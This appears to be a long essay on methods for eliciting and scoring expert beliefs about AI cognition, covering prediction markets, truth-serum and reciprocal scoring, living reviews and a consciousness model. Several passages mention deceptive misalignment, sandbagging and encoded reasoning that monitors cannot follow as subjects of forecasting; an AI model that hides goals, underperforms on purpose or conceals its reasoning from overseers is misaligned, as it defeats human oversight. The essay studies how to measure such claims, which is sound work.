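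Traders also have to predict how the judge will interpret the question. One condition in a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power was that something prevented him from fulfilling his duties. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses whether missing a meeting because he was stuck in an elevator would count. The word "introspective" leaves even more room for interpretation. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 95% chance that a model meets a weak definition and a 10% chance that it meets a strong one. If he learns that the judge favours the weak definition, he should be willing to pay up to 95 cents for a $1 contract, and the price will rise even though nobody has learned anything about the model.

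### Live questions about AI minds

Several public forecasting questions concern what happens inside AI systems. Some are on Metaculus, which pools forecasters' probabilities without trading. *Will Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (will_aldred, 2023) and *Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (will_aldred, 2023) are about the future opinions of two philosophers who have written on AI consciousness. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question on whether one of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs) will claim to be conscious. A Manifold market, *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated*, is linked to a research paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Traders bet on when someone will show that a leading model reasons better by using concepts that human experts cannot follow.

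| Question | What settles it | Participants | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Long believes there is conscious AI before 2030 | Long's belief | 28 | 61%, November 2025 |
| David Chalmers believes the same | Chalmers's belief | 18 | 57%, November 2025 |
| One of the first AGIs claims to be conscious | The system's claim | 233 | About 65%, November 2025 |
| A conscious computer before 2050 | A declaration by ten or more qualified experts | 12 | 60%, September 2025 |
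| "Alien reasoning" by 1 January 2030 | A demonstration in a leading model | 2 | 34%, May 2026 |

None of these numbers is a credence that an AI system is or will be conscious. The first two are forecasts of what one person will believe. The fourth depends on a declaration because no universally accepted test of consciousness exists, a reason given in the related Manifold market *In what year will a conscious computer be built?* But the declaration needs only ten signatories, each with a relevant PhD, a research post and peer-reviewed publications. Thousands of people qualify, so ten could sign even if nearly all their colleagues disagreed.

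The question about AGI has by far the most participants, perhaps because anyone could observe the outcome. That also makes it a poor guide to cognition, since developers can train a model to claim or deny consciousness. A price can mean little when a market has only two traders, as the reasoning market does. In May 2026, its prices implied a 17% chance of a demonstration by 1 July 2026 but only a 34% chance by 2030. It would be odd for half the total chance to fall within the first couple of months.

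Manifold's *Will deceptive misalignment occur in any AI system before 2030?* comes closer to scheming, in which a model hides goals of its own. A system counts if it understood the intended behaviour well during training but then, in use or in adversarial testing, behaves as if it had different goals. Planning deception in its written reasoning also counts. But whether a system "understood" something or had a consistent goal is itself a claim about model cognition, so the judge must settle the kind of dispute that the market was meant to measure.

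Other organisers resolve a market by a person's stated credence. Manifold's *When will I believe an AI is conscious with >66% credence?*, with 15 traders, depends on the organiser's own opinion, so traders have at least as much reason to study the organiser as the models. The organiser gave ChatGPT a 33% chance of being conscious and suggested experiments that might change that estimate, such as asking a model how similar its experiences of different words are and then trying to predict its answers from its activations.

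Even a whole profession's survey answers are difficult to predict. In *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019), 59 Metaculus forecasters predicted a result from a survey of philosophers about the consciousness of future AI systems. Their pooled forecast was 52.7, and the result was 39.19.

### Developers as insiders

Hanson was not very worried about insider trading in science. "Fortunately nature has no insiders or employees," he wrote. But AI models do have insiders, since a developer's staff can see a model's activations, its training history and unpublished test results, while outsiders often see only its answers. If insiders trade, the price may become more accurate, but it will no longer show what the wider field believes.

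Fear of insiders can also drive other traders away. Suppose an outside researcher has a credence of 70% that a model will pass a test, and she offers to buy a contract for 65 cents. She expects to gain 5 cents. But an insider who knows the result will always accept her offer if the model failed and never if it passed. If, whatever the result, there is also a 50% chance that an uninformed trader would accept, her expected profit from making the offer is

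0.7 × 0.5 × 35 − 0.3 × 1 × 65 ≈ −7 cents

An automated market maker partly protects a trader without inside information, because it will sell to her whether the model passed or failed. The sponsor bears the loss to insiders, up to a known limit.

Developers can also affect the outcome. A company can retrain a model, withhold access to it, delay a report or choose the words that a judge will later interpret, whereas Hanson thought that traders would have little opportunity to change the answer to basic questions about nature. Manifold's markets on ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that pose greater risks, show how much an outcome can depend on the company. Those markets concern capability and risk, but a market on sandbagging could have the same weakness.

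Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The organiser of the Manifold market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* planned to resolve it as "yes", but another user objected that Anthropic seemed to be deliberately avoiding the claim that the model itself was ASL-3. People who helped to draft the announcement would have had an advantage over any outside expert. The judge of another Manifold market on ASL-3 models said he would wait for Anthropic's own verdict if the answer wasn't obvious. A third market, *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies as ASL-3?*, becomes void if the company announces a policy against disclosing the information.

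The best protection is to ask about models whose weights are already public, as in the proposed question about Qwen3-235B. The developer cannot change those weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run the test. The team that runs it will still know the result first, so organisers should bar its members from trading. For closed models, organisers could ask outside researchers for their credences privately before opening the market to everyone, so that the outsiders' view is on record even if insiders move the price.

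AI systems now trade on prediction markets. In the comments on a Manifold market about AI in 2026, an account describes itself as three Claude Opus 4.6 agents and offers "an insider perspective". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people using AI forecasters have made large profits on the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. If programs, possibly including the model being asked about, do most of the trading on a question about model cognition, the price may be a good forecast but a poor record of what researchers believe.

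### Markets that choose the experiment

Researchers run only a few of the experiments they propose. In a decision market, people trade on the outcome they expect from each option, and the prices help determine which options go ahead. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used a decision market to choose which social science studies to replicate.

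The project started with 41 experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, all run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. A study counted as replicated if a repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. First, 162 researchers privately gave a probability for each study. They then traded for two weeks through Hanson's market maker, with the liquidity parameter b set at 100. Each trader had 100 tokens, worth $50, so moving one study from 50% to 70% would have cost a trader about half of that.

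The rule was to replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the other 17 at random. Without the random choice, contracts on the middle 17 could never have paid out, and traders would have ignored any study they expected to end up there. A contract on a successful replication paid one token in the top and bottom groups but 8.5 tokens for the two random studies. This made up for the low chance of selection:

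(2/17) × 8.5 = 1

A contract was therefore worth the same on average whichever group the study ended up in, so traders had no reason to push a study from one group to another. Contracts were riskier in the middle group, though, where most of them paid nothing.

In the top group, 10 of the 12 studies replicated (83%), compared with 4 of 12 in the bottom group (33%). The average prices had implied replication rates of 87% and 30%. Across all 26 replications, the correlation between price and outcome was 0.505. Holzmeister and colleagues call this suggestive evidence because it missed the strict standard they had set in advance. They had expected a correlation of about 0.67, since choosing studies with extreme prices should make a relationship easier to see.

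The private survey did almost as well as the market. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.476 with the outcomes. Its Brier score was 0.202, against 0.188 for the market, a difference that could easily be chance. Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge that a poll may be a sensible alternative because it takes fewer resources. The market's advantage may also come partly from its timing, since the same people traded after they had thought about every study for the survey.

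A decision market might be more practical for model cognition than for social science because traders would be paid sooner. The 26 replications took almost two years, but a team could run the three-answer introspection test on an open model much faster. With 20 proposed tests, organisers could run the three that best met their selection rule and one of the other 17 at random, paying 17 tokens per winning contract on the randomly chosen test.

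Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that choosing studies with market prices near 50% could yield the most information, because their results are the most uncertain. For broad claims about cognition, that rule could waste effort, because a test can be hard to predict and still have nearly the same pass rate whether or not the model is introspective. Before opening the market, organisers should therefore ask researchers to estimate the pass rate in each case, and drop the test if the two estimates are nearly the same.

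## Scoring answers when nobody can check the truth

Brier scores and prediction markets need a known outcome. If nobody ever settles whether a model is introspective in the strong sense, organisers can reward a careful answer only by comparing it with other people's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of doing this.

The simplest method is to reward people when their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish built an image-labelling game in which two strangers scored when they typed the same description of a picture. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx is better off typing "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell which kind it is. Rewarding agreement therefore encourages people to withhold whatever only they know.

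### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer. People earn points when their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who picks answer j scores

ln(xⱼ / gⱼ) + Σ xₖ × ln(pₖ / xₖ)

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who picked answer k, gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pₖ is this respondent's own prediction. The sum runs over all the answers. The first term is the information score. The second is a penalty for predicting the shares badly and is zero for a perfect prediction.

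Suppose a hundred researchers each run a private test of whether a model sandbagged. They all know that the test comes out positive 90% of the time if the model sandbagged and 60% of the time if it didn't. They all start with a credence of 4/7, or about 57%, that it did. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises that to 67% and a negative result lowers it to 25%, so those with positive results answer yes and the others answer no. Researchers with positive results predict that 80% of the group will answer yes, and those with negative results predict 67.5%.

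| | If the model sandbagged | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 79% | 75% |
| Information score for "yes" | +0.13 | −0.22 |
| Information score for "no" | −0.74 | +0.50 |

A researcher with a positive result does not know which column applies, but her credence of 67% gives her an expected information score of +0.02 for answering yes and −0.33 for answering no. Someone with a negative result expects −0.13 for yes and +0.19 for no. Both expect to score higher by answering honestly, even though nobody finds out whether the model sandbagged. This works because people treat their own result as evidence about everyone else's. The researcher with a positive result expects 80% to answer yes and knows that those with negative results will predict a lower share, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction.

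The proof depends on strong assumptions. Respondents must start with the same credence, interpret the same evidence in the same way, and expect everyone else to be honest. There must also be many respondents, and they must choose from a list of answers instead of giving probabilities. Lehmann notes that in publicly available data from related studies, people often start with very different views. Respondents who collude can also earn at least as much as they would by being honest, so honesty is not the only stable outcome.

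Most experiments on the truth serum have not really tested the formula. The researchers just tell participants that honest answers earn the most, which is true only if the assumptions hold. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who were asked hypothetically said they would give 77%, but those who were also told that honest answers would earn them more said 47%.

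There is a little evidence on whether the scores themselves encourage honesty. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants got no such assurance but saw their scores after each question. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer names that the researchers had made up. Gao and colleagues had a less encouraging result with peer prediction, a closely related method. Their participants played many rounds, could see what each combination of answers paid, and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. People who received a fixed fee were more honest.

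The experiments closest to questions about introspection are about philosophy. Schoenegger told one group that honest answers would score better under the truth serum, and their answers differed significantly from a control group's on four of seven philosophical questions. A follow-up with different questions found no effect. Even the first result does not show that the answers became more accurate. Lehmann points out that these methods assume respondents have noisy evidence of a shared truth, and that it is unclear whether this holds for philosophical questions.

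### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec later worked with Seung and McCoy on a rule for choosing the group's answer. It picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. If 60% answer yes but people predicted on average that 75% would, the rule picks no, because 40% answered no and people had predicted only 25%.

These are the numbers in the sandbagging example when the model did not sandbag. The majority is wrong and the average credence is an unhelpful 50%, but the rule gets the right answer. If the model did sandbag, 90% answer yes, more than the predicted 79%, so the rule picks yes. The rule works only if respondents know roughly how common each answer would be in each case. If they have no idea and all predict 50%, as many NLP researchers may have done when they predicted their colleagues' views, the rule picks the majority answer.

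In the original experiments, published in 2017, the surprisingly popular answer was correct more often than a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence. Lehmann objects that these votes are weak baselines and that the individual respondents were not much better than chance. Wilkening and colleagues replicated the original result, but in their study the surprisingly popular answer was not significantly more accurate than either kind of vote. Three other studies found little advantage over simpler methods.

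### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that works with probabilities and other numbers. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close her answer is to the other group's median. If she thinks the others are able and diligent, her best guess about their median should be her best guess about the truth.

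A randomised trial tested whether people forecast as well when rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters as when rewarded for matching the actual outcomes. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including measures of COVID-19, the weather and oil prices. Each group was offered five $100 prizes. In one group they would go to the people closest to the outcomes, in another to those closest to the panel, and in a control group to people drawn at random. Measured in standard deviations of the control group, with lower scores better, the median error score was −0.53 in the outcome group, −0.52 in the panel group and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the panel group did slightly but significantly worse than the outcome group, though still better than the control group.

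So scoring people against a good panel can replace scoring them against the truth as a way to motivate them. But Lehmann points out that participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves, rather than those of a group like their own. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes that depended on the real outcomes. A panel would have no such incentive on a question nobody could settle.

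The second study used reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers couldn't be checked. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers and point to later research that agrees with parts of the ranking.

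The teams also forecast how many people would die in total if policy did not change suddenly. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. Their pooled median for 2021 was 110,212, but almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September of that year. Scoring against the truth might not have produced better forecasts so early in the pandemic. But reciprocal scores cannot reveal an error that both teams share, however large.

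Forecasters can also agree on an answer without working hard. In an example from the paper, three people win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can win by all saying zero, by all saying 100 million after a quick search, or by all saying 500 million after serious modelling. Karger and colleagues show that only the serious modelling option is stable if all three know that at least one of them always works hard, and all three believe that hard work leads everyone to the same number. The second condition is doubtful for introspection, where people who know the experiments well still disagree.

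### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to markets. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, a random draw may end the market. The last report then takes the place of the truth. If someone moved the forecast from p to q and the last report is r, she receives

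r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For example, a researcher who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the final report is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything.

The last few participants receive a flat fee instead of being scored, because someone near the end could otherwise profit by misleading the person who makes the last report. Earlier participants have less opportunity to do this, since the last person also sees evidence from everyone who came in between. To score 40 people on average and pay ten a flat fee, organisers would give the market a 1 in 50 chance of ending after each report.

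Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning each participant does best by being honest if everyone else is. They assume that participants start with the same credence, reason perfectly by Bayes' rule and are risk-neutral. Each participant must also have some evidence that is independent of everyone else's, conditional on whether the claim is true. For claims about model introspection, most people's evidence comes from the same few papers, so later participants may add much less new evidence than the proof requires.

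The paper says that its design still needs empirical tests, but researchers have tested simpler versions. Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn after seeing a few draws. A market that paid out at its own closing price was as accurate as one that paid out on the true share. But so few participants passed the comprehension check that many may not have noticed the unusual payout rule. Slamka and colleagues compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market, using only 78 people. The self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

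### How the methods would handle "this model is introspective"

Suppose the hundred researchers are now asked whether a model is introspective in the strong sense. As before, they start at 57%, each test the model once, and believe that the pass rate is 90% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The claim is in fact false, because the model only detects anomalies. But the test has a flaw of the kind Singh and colleagues found in the injection experiments, and the model passes 90% of the time. Then 90% of the researchers answer yes, against an average prediction of 79%, so the surprisingly popular rule picks yes. The truth serum gives an information score of +0.13 to everyone the test misled and −0.74 to anyone who answers no, including a researcher who has discovered the flaw.

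A shared definition can have the same effect. Suppose everyone agrees that the model meets a weak definition of "introspective" and fails a strong one. If 55% answer yes because they use the weak definition, but people had predicted that only 40% would, then "yes" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. That result reflects how researchers use the word. If they adopted a stricter definition after reading an influential paper, the rule might pick "no" a year later, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model.

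The other two methods reward following a fashionable view. Under reciprocal scoring, a sceptic with a credence of 10% who expects the other group's median to be 60% adds 0.25 to her expected squared error by reporting her real opinion. In a self-resolving market, if she lowers the forecast from 80% to 20% and later participants raise it so that the last report is 80%, she loses 0.83. In an ordinary market with the same scoring, she would have gained 1.39 if a judge had eventually ruled the claim false.

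Karger and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They recommend choosing forecasters with strong records, so that forecasters no longer gain by betting that their peers are biased. They recommend large teams for cases where a forecaster has information that the other group may lack. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

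They also assume that forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. In their model, a forecaster reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the average estimate she expects from the others. These two numbers are the same if her evidence is unbiased and she has nothing else to base her guess about the others on. But researchers who work on introspection read each other's papers, so the sceptic knows that her colleagues disagree with her. If she cared equally about the truth and the prize, she would report 35%, halfway between her own 10% and the 60% she expects from them.

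The reply about strong records is reasonable for pandemics or elections, where forecasters can earn a record on similar questions, but no one has such a record on broad claims about model cognition. Large teams would not help with a developer's unpublished test results either, because no outsider has even a 10% chance of finding them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, offers a more modest defence, presenting scores of this kind as a supplement to objective ones.

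After reviewing the evidence, Lehmann concludes that nobody can yet recommend these methods for science, policy or business. Simply asking people usually works fairly well, and a confusing payment scheme can make their answers worse.

### Adding a question that somebody can settle

Choice-matching, which Lehmann considers easier to understand than the truth serum, asks respondents to answer the broad question and also to forecast something that people can later check. Their pay depends partly on the accuracy of their own forecast and partly on the accuracy of the forecasts made by everyone who gave the same answer to the broad question.

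For example, researchers could say whether a model is introspective and give a probability that it will pass the three-answer introspection test. Suppose those who answer yes give a 70% chance of a pass and those who answer no give 40%. A researcher who also believes the chance is 70% expects an average Brier score of 0.21 from the first group and 0.30 from the second, so she will want to answer yes.

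That is a problem if a researcher expects a pass but thinks the model is not introspective, perhaps because she believes that introspection requires second-order computation. She would earn more by saying that it is. Choice-matching works only if people expect those who share their broad view to make the most accurate forecasts. A study in Warsaw shows how easily organisers can misjudge this. Zawojska and Krawczyk matched people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their donations to reforestation, but only 54% of participants thought that people who would pay more for solar panels would also donate more, and 25% thought they would donate less.

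If organisers can settle even a few of the claims, they may not need any of these methods. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when each answer has only a chance of being scored. Organisers could ask about ten proposed experiments, run one chosen at random and score only that one, and researchers would still do best by answering honestly about all ten.

### The LEAP question

Predictions about other people's answers can also mislead readers, as they did with the LEAP survey's question about rapid AI progress. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced LEAP on 10 November 2025, it presented the average predictions as the chances of those scenarios. A footnote in the full report gave a third description, saying the question asked for the probability that panellists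 would choose each scenario.

On the EA Forum, a user complained that the report had left out the words "best matching". Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, agreed to add them but defended presenting the numbers as probabilities, citing the work on reciprocal scoring. The user objected that the panellists had not given probabilities, because someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%.

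titotal took up the argument with Murphy and with Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP and is an author of both the reciprocal scoring and the self-resolving market papers. By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, and titotal published a full explanation a few days later.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores squared errors, so titotal's imaginary expert, whose credence in rapid progress is 23%, should predict that 36% of the panel will choose "rapid". If LEAP scored absolute errors, she should predict 20%, the share she expects if progress is not rapid, which she thinks is more likely. Few people would work this out during a survey, especially when the question is three and a half pages long. titotal suspects that many answered a different question from the one asked. If so, we cannot recover what they believed from the corrected wording.

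Karger's reason for asking about the panel was that a stubborn panellist might call progress rapid whatever happened, but could still usefully predict what his colleagues would say. titotal replied that a prediction of 50% is ambiguous. It could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. Karger also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

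Anyone who writes or reports such questions should distinguish a predicted share of people from the probability that a claim is true. "Researchers expect 40% of their colleagues to call this model introspective" is a different finding from "researchers give a 40% chance that this model is introspective", and headlines should use the question's wording. Survey writers should repeat the exact question next to the answer box and say which of the two respondents should give.

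Besides the credence, titotal suggests asking what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. For introspection, organisers could define the term, then ask what share of colleagues will call the model introspective in two years if it meets the definition, and what share will if it does not. A researcher who answers 60% to both thinks her colleagues' opinions will not depend on whether the claim is true, so paying her to predict those opinions would give her no reason to reveal what she knows about the model.

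## Living reviews and evidence models that are updated

A credence is easier to interpret when it appears alongside the evidence behind it. Medicine uses living systematic reviews to keep evidence up to date. Research on AI has looser versions of these reviews, and one model that uses evidence about a system to estimate the probability that it is conscious.

### How a living review works

An ordinary systematic review answers a fixed question, such as whether a drug reduces deaths from COVID-19. The authors write down in advance where they will search, which studies they will include and how they will combine the results, so they can't pick the studies that suit them. A living review keeps the question and rules but repeats the search.

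*Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* is the plan for a living review due to start in April 2020. Two investigators would get new search results every week and independently decide which new trials to include. The team would then recalculate each treatment's effects, and a steering committee would judge whether the new evidence justified publishing an update.

Recalculating so often makes false positives more likely. If researchers test a drug with no effect once at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 5% chance of seeming to help or harm, but the chance rises to about 14% if they test the accumulating data five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result. The team therefore planned to use trial sequential analysis, which sets a stricter threshold while data are sparse. Reviewers of introspection research would need a similar precaution if researchers kept adding trials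 to an experiment until a model passed.

### Why a GRADE rating is not a credence

Medical reviewers commonly use a scale called GRADE to rate their certainty in each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means the reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to their estimate. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and moves down if the trials were badly run, disagree with each other, had too few participants or studied the wrong kind of patient, or if unfavourable results seem to be missing. Evidence from observational studies usually starts at low.

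These ratings describe how well the studies measure an effect, not how likely a claim is to be true. Large trials might show with high certainty that a drug does not reduce deaths, and a reader should then have a very low credence that it does. A rating of "very low" could go with a credence of 50%, or of 99% if there are good reasons outside the studies, as there are for believing without a randomised trial that parachutes save lives.

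The ratings aren't numerical, so researchers can't compute a Brier score for them. They can still measure discrimination by checking whether highly rated estimates stay stable more often than poorly rated ones as new trials come in. To measure calibration, they would first have to decide how often a "high" estimate should stay stable. If 88% of them did, the ratings would be overconfident if "high" meant 95%, but underconfident if it meant 80%.

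GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating would still be useful in a review of model cognition. For example, GRADE can lower a rating when the patients studied differ from those the review is about. A review of model cognition could do the same when researchers test introspection by injecting concepts, which does not happen in ordinary use.

### How living reviews kept up during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was a demanding test for living reviews, because trials appeared quickly and doctors needed the results. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) identified 97 living reviews on COVID-19 published by November 2022. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 from Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews that had helped to pioneer the format. By June 2023, 13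 of them had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once. Six had a published schedule of updates every four to six months, but only one of these was updated on schedule.

De Silva and colleagues could compare the trials covered by 16 reviews of treatment and prevention with a comprehensive list kept for Australia's treatment guidelines. Of 241 relevant trials, the reviews covered or at least listed 122. The other 119 had more than 36,000 participants in total. Most of these came out after the latest version of the review, but 49 came out while the review was awaiting publication.

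A review's conclusion can still hold when trials are missing from it, and most of the six authors interviewed thought theirs did. But of the 12 reviews that were updated, six reported changed conclusions, two reported no change, and four did not report either way. Teams may have updated sooner when they expected a change, so conclusions may change less often than these figures suggest. Even so, the figures are reason enough for a reader to be wary of an old review labelled "living".

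The failure was partly because funding ran out and authors went back to their normal jobs. Publication also slowed. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. One author said her team needed no further updates, "but there is no way to show that".

Across all versions, the median time from search to publication was 152 days. At that pace, a review whose search found a paper on introspection in late November 2026 would be published in late April 2027, when people may have moved on to newer models. A living review of model cognition would need much shorter entries than Cochrane's and a way to publish them within days.

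### What exists for AI

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, resembles a living review because it has interim updates between full editions. But it covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as a whole, so it is not the natural place to look up opinion on one claim about one model's cognition.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, goes into more detail about individual research programmes. Its authors processed every alignment paper on the preprint site arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and arranged about 800 links by topic. The fuller entries list how the work is supposed to help, critiques of it, its funders and roughly how many people do it. The authors describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of these topics and spent about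 two hours on each entry.

The review is a good guide to what researchers are doing, but less useful for finding out what they believe. Lindsey's introspection paper, for example, appears in a list of Anthropic's outputs with no comment on how convincing it is. The probabilities in the review include individual company leaders' public estimates of the chance of "AI doom", which range from about 0% to 25% and concern the future of AI, not the workings of a model.

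Arb Research invites readers to point out mistakes and adds corrections to the text. It also tracks ideas that didn't work out, and readers can compare one year's edition with the next. But a correction to the text doesn't show whether anyone's credence changed, or by how much.

A newer survey, *the state of ai consciousness research*, collects experiments that bear on whether AI systems have subjective experience. These experiments are scattered across journals, preprints, blog posts and unpublished manuscripts. Anyone maintaining a living review of model cognition would have to search all of these, whereas Cochrane's reviewers could find most of what they needed in medical databases.

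### The Digital Consciousness Model

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released its Digital Consciousness Model in January 2026. The model estimates the probability that a system is conscious, meaning it has subjective experience. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* describes the model as a first version that researchers can revise as AI systems change.

The modellers start from 13 "stances", or views about what counts as evidence of consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, according to which a system is conscious if a central store broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Others are rules of thumb, such as the idea that a system is more likely to be conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person. Each stance emphasises some of 20 general features, such as intelligence, self-modelling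 and biological similarity to animals known to be conscious. The modellers link these features to 206 more concrete indicators, such as being made of carbon or solving a particular set of visual puzzles.

Experts estimate the probability that the system has each indicator. The modellers average these estimates and simulate hundreds of versions of the system, so that an indicator with an average estimate of 60% is present in about 60% of the versions. For each version, the program uses Bayes' rule to go from the indicators to the features, and from the features to a probability of consciousness under each stance.

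Two settings determine how much a feature counts. "Support" is how much more common the feature is in conscious systems than in others. "Demandingness" is how rarely systems that aren't conscious have it. After reading the literature and consulting specialists, the modellers chose a setting for each link from a nine-point verbal scale and converted the words into numbers. For example, the blog post *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* reports that self-modelling has strong support and is strongly demanding under attention schema theory, which holds that consciousness comes from a system's model of its own attention.

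That combination has a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 if the feature is present and 0.3 if it is absent. A likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is conscious than if it isn't. The modellers gave every system a prior, or starting probability, of 1/6, which is the same as odds of 0.2. So if self-modelling were the only feature, and the experts were sure about it, the result would be

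present: 0.2 × 6.7 = 1.34, or 57%

absent: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or about 6%

To combine the stances, the modellers asked 13 experts to rate the plausibility of each from 0 to 10 and turned the average ratings into weights. The experts disagreed widely. For example, two gave 0 to the stance that looks for analogies with living organisms, and three gave it 9. Averaging removed most of this disagreement and left every stance with between 3% and 11% of the total weight, so equal weights give nearly the same results.

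| System | Who judged the indicators | Probability from a prior of 1/6 | Range across stances | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | The modellers | 85% | 60% to 96% | 28 |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 49% | 20% to 82% | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 16 experts, 10 of them in part | 8% | 2% to 57% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | The modellers | 0.6% | up to 3% | 0.05 |

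The evidence raised the probability for chickens under every stance. It raised the probability for language models under only four, most of all under the stance that looks for rich and complex thinking, which gave 57%. The stances that emphasise biology and having a body gave chickens their highest probabilities and language models their lowest.

The 8% is a median over the simulation runs. Four stances gave language models a probability of consciousness above 1/6, one of them 57%, and none gave less than 2%. The simple average of the 13 stances' results must therefore be at least 9%, and could be much higher. Using this average would make the evidence against consciousness look weaker than the published ratio of 0.43, which the modellers calculated from the 8%. The median credence was also far below the mean in the survey of AI researchers.

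### How much to trust the probabilities

The modellers do not endorse the 8% figure, mainly because it depends so much on the prior. They chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. With a likelihood ratio of 0.43, a prior of 10% would fall to about 5%, 50% to about 30%, and 90% to about 79%. The modellers are more confident in the direction of the evidence and in the ranking of the four systems, which generally stayed the same when they changed the prior.

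In the blogger's experience, people who believe chickens are conscious are usually also more inclined to believe that AI is, even though the stances that favour chickens tend to count against language models. Priors may also explain this, since some people may start out more willing to think that any given thing is conscious.

Some readers objected that a model must be broken if it gives only about an 80% probability that humans are conscious. The blogger replies that this is what a Martian should conclude from the indicators if it knew all of our science but nothing about Earth's inhabitants, and started with a probability of 1/6 for each of them. Humans have other evidence, since each of us knows of at least one conscious human. This reply is good, and it also suggests a way to improve the model. If we are surer that humans are conscious than that any theory is right, the model should give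 less weight to a stance that gives humans a low score.

A more serious problem is that nobody can check the model against known answers. The modellers point out that it gives sensible results for humans and ELIZA, but they judged the indicators for both themselves. Both are also easy cases at opposite extremes, and the model could be right about them but still wrong about the cases in between.

Some results depend heavily on how the modellers turned words into numbers. When they merged the nine levels of support and demandingness into five, the ranking of the systems stayed about the same, but the probability for humans under global workspace theory fell from around 80% to around 40%.

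The program also treats indicators as more independent than they are. If several indicators reflect the same underlying ability, counting each one separately exaggerates the evidence. The modellers group related indicators together, which reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

The simulations also treat indicators as independent. Suppose experts give each of 100 indicators a probability of 50%. If the program draws them independently, nearly every simulated system will have between 40 and 60 of them. If the indicators all depended on one unknown fact, each system would have either all of them or none. Real indicators are somewhere in between, so the results should be more spread out than the program's. The blogger therefore reads too much into the narrow spread for language models when taking it as a sign that we are "pretty certain" how uncertain to be.

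Experts' opinions about consciousness can also affect the results through their answers about the indicators. For example, experts are asked whether the system consistently prefers some activities to others. Someone who doubts that machines have minds may deny that a language model "prefers" anything, however consistent its choices are. The modellers acknowledge this and want to recruit more varied experts and test whether the experts' answers about indicators follow their views on machine consciousness.

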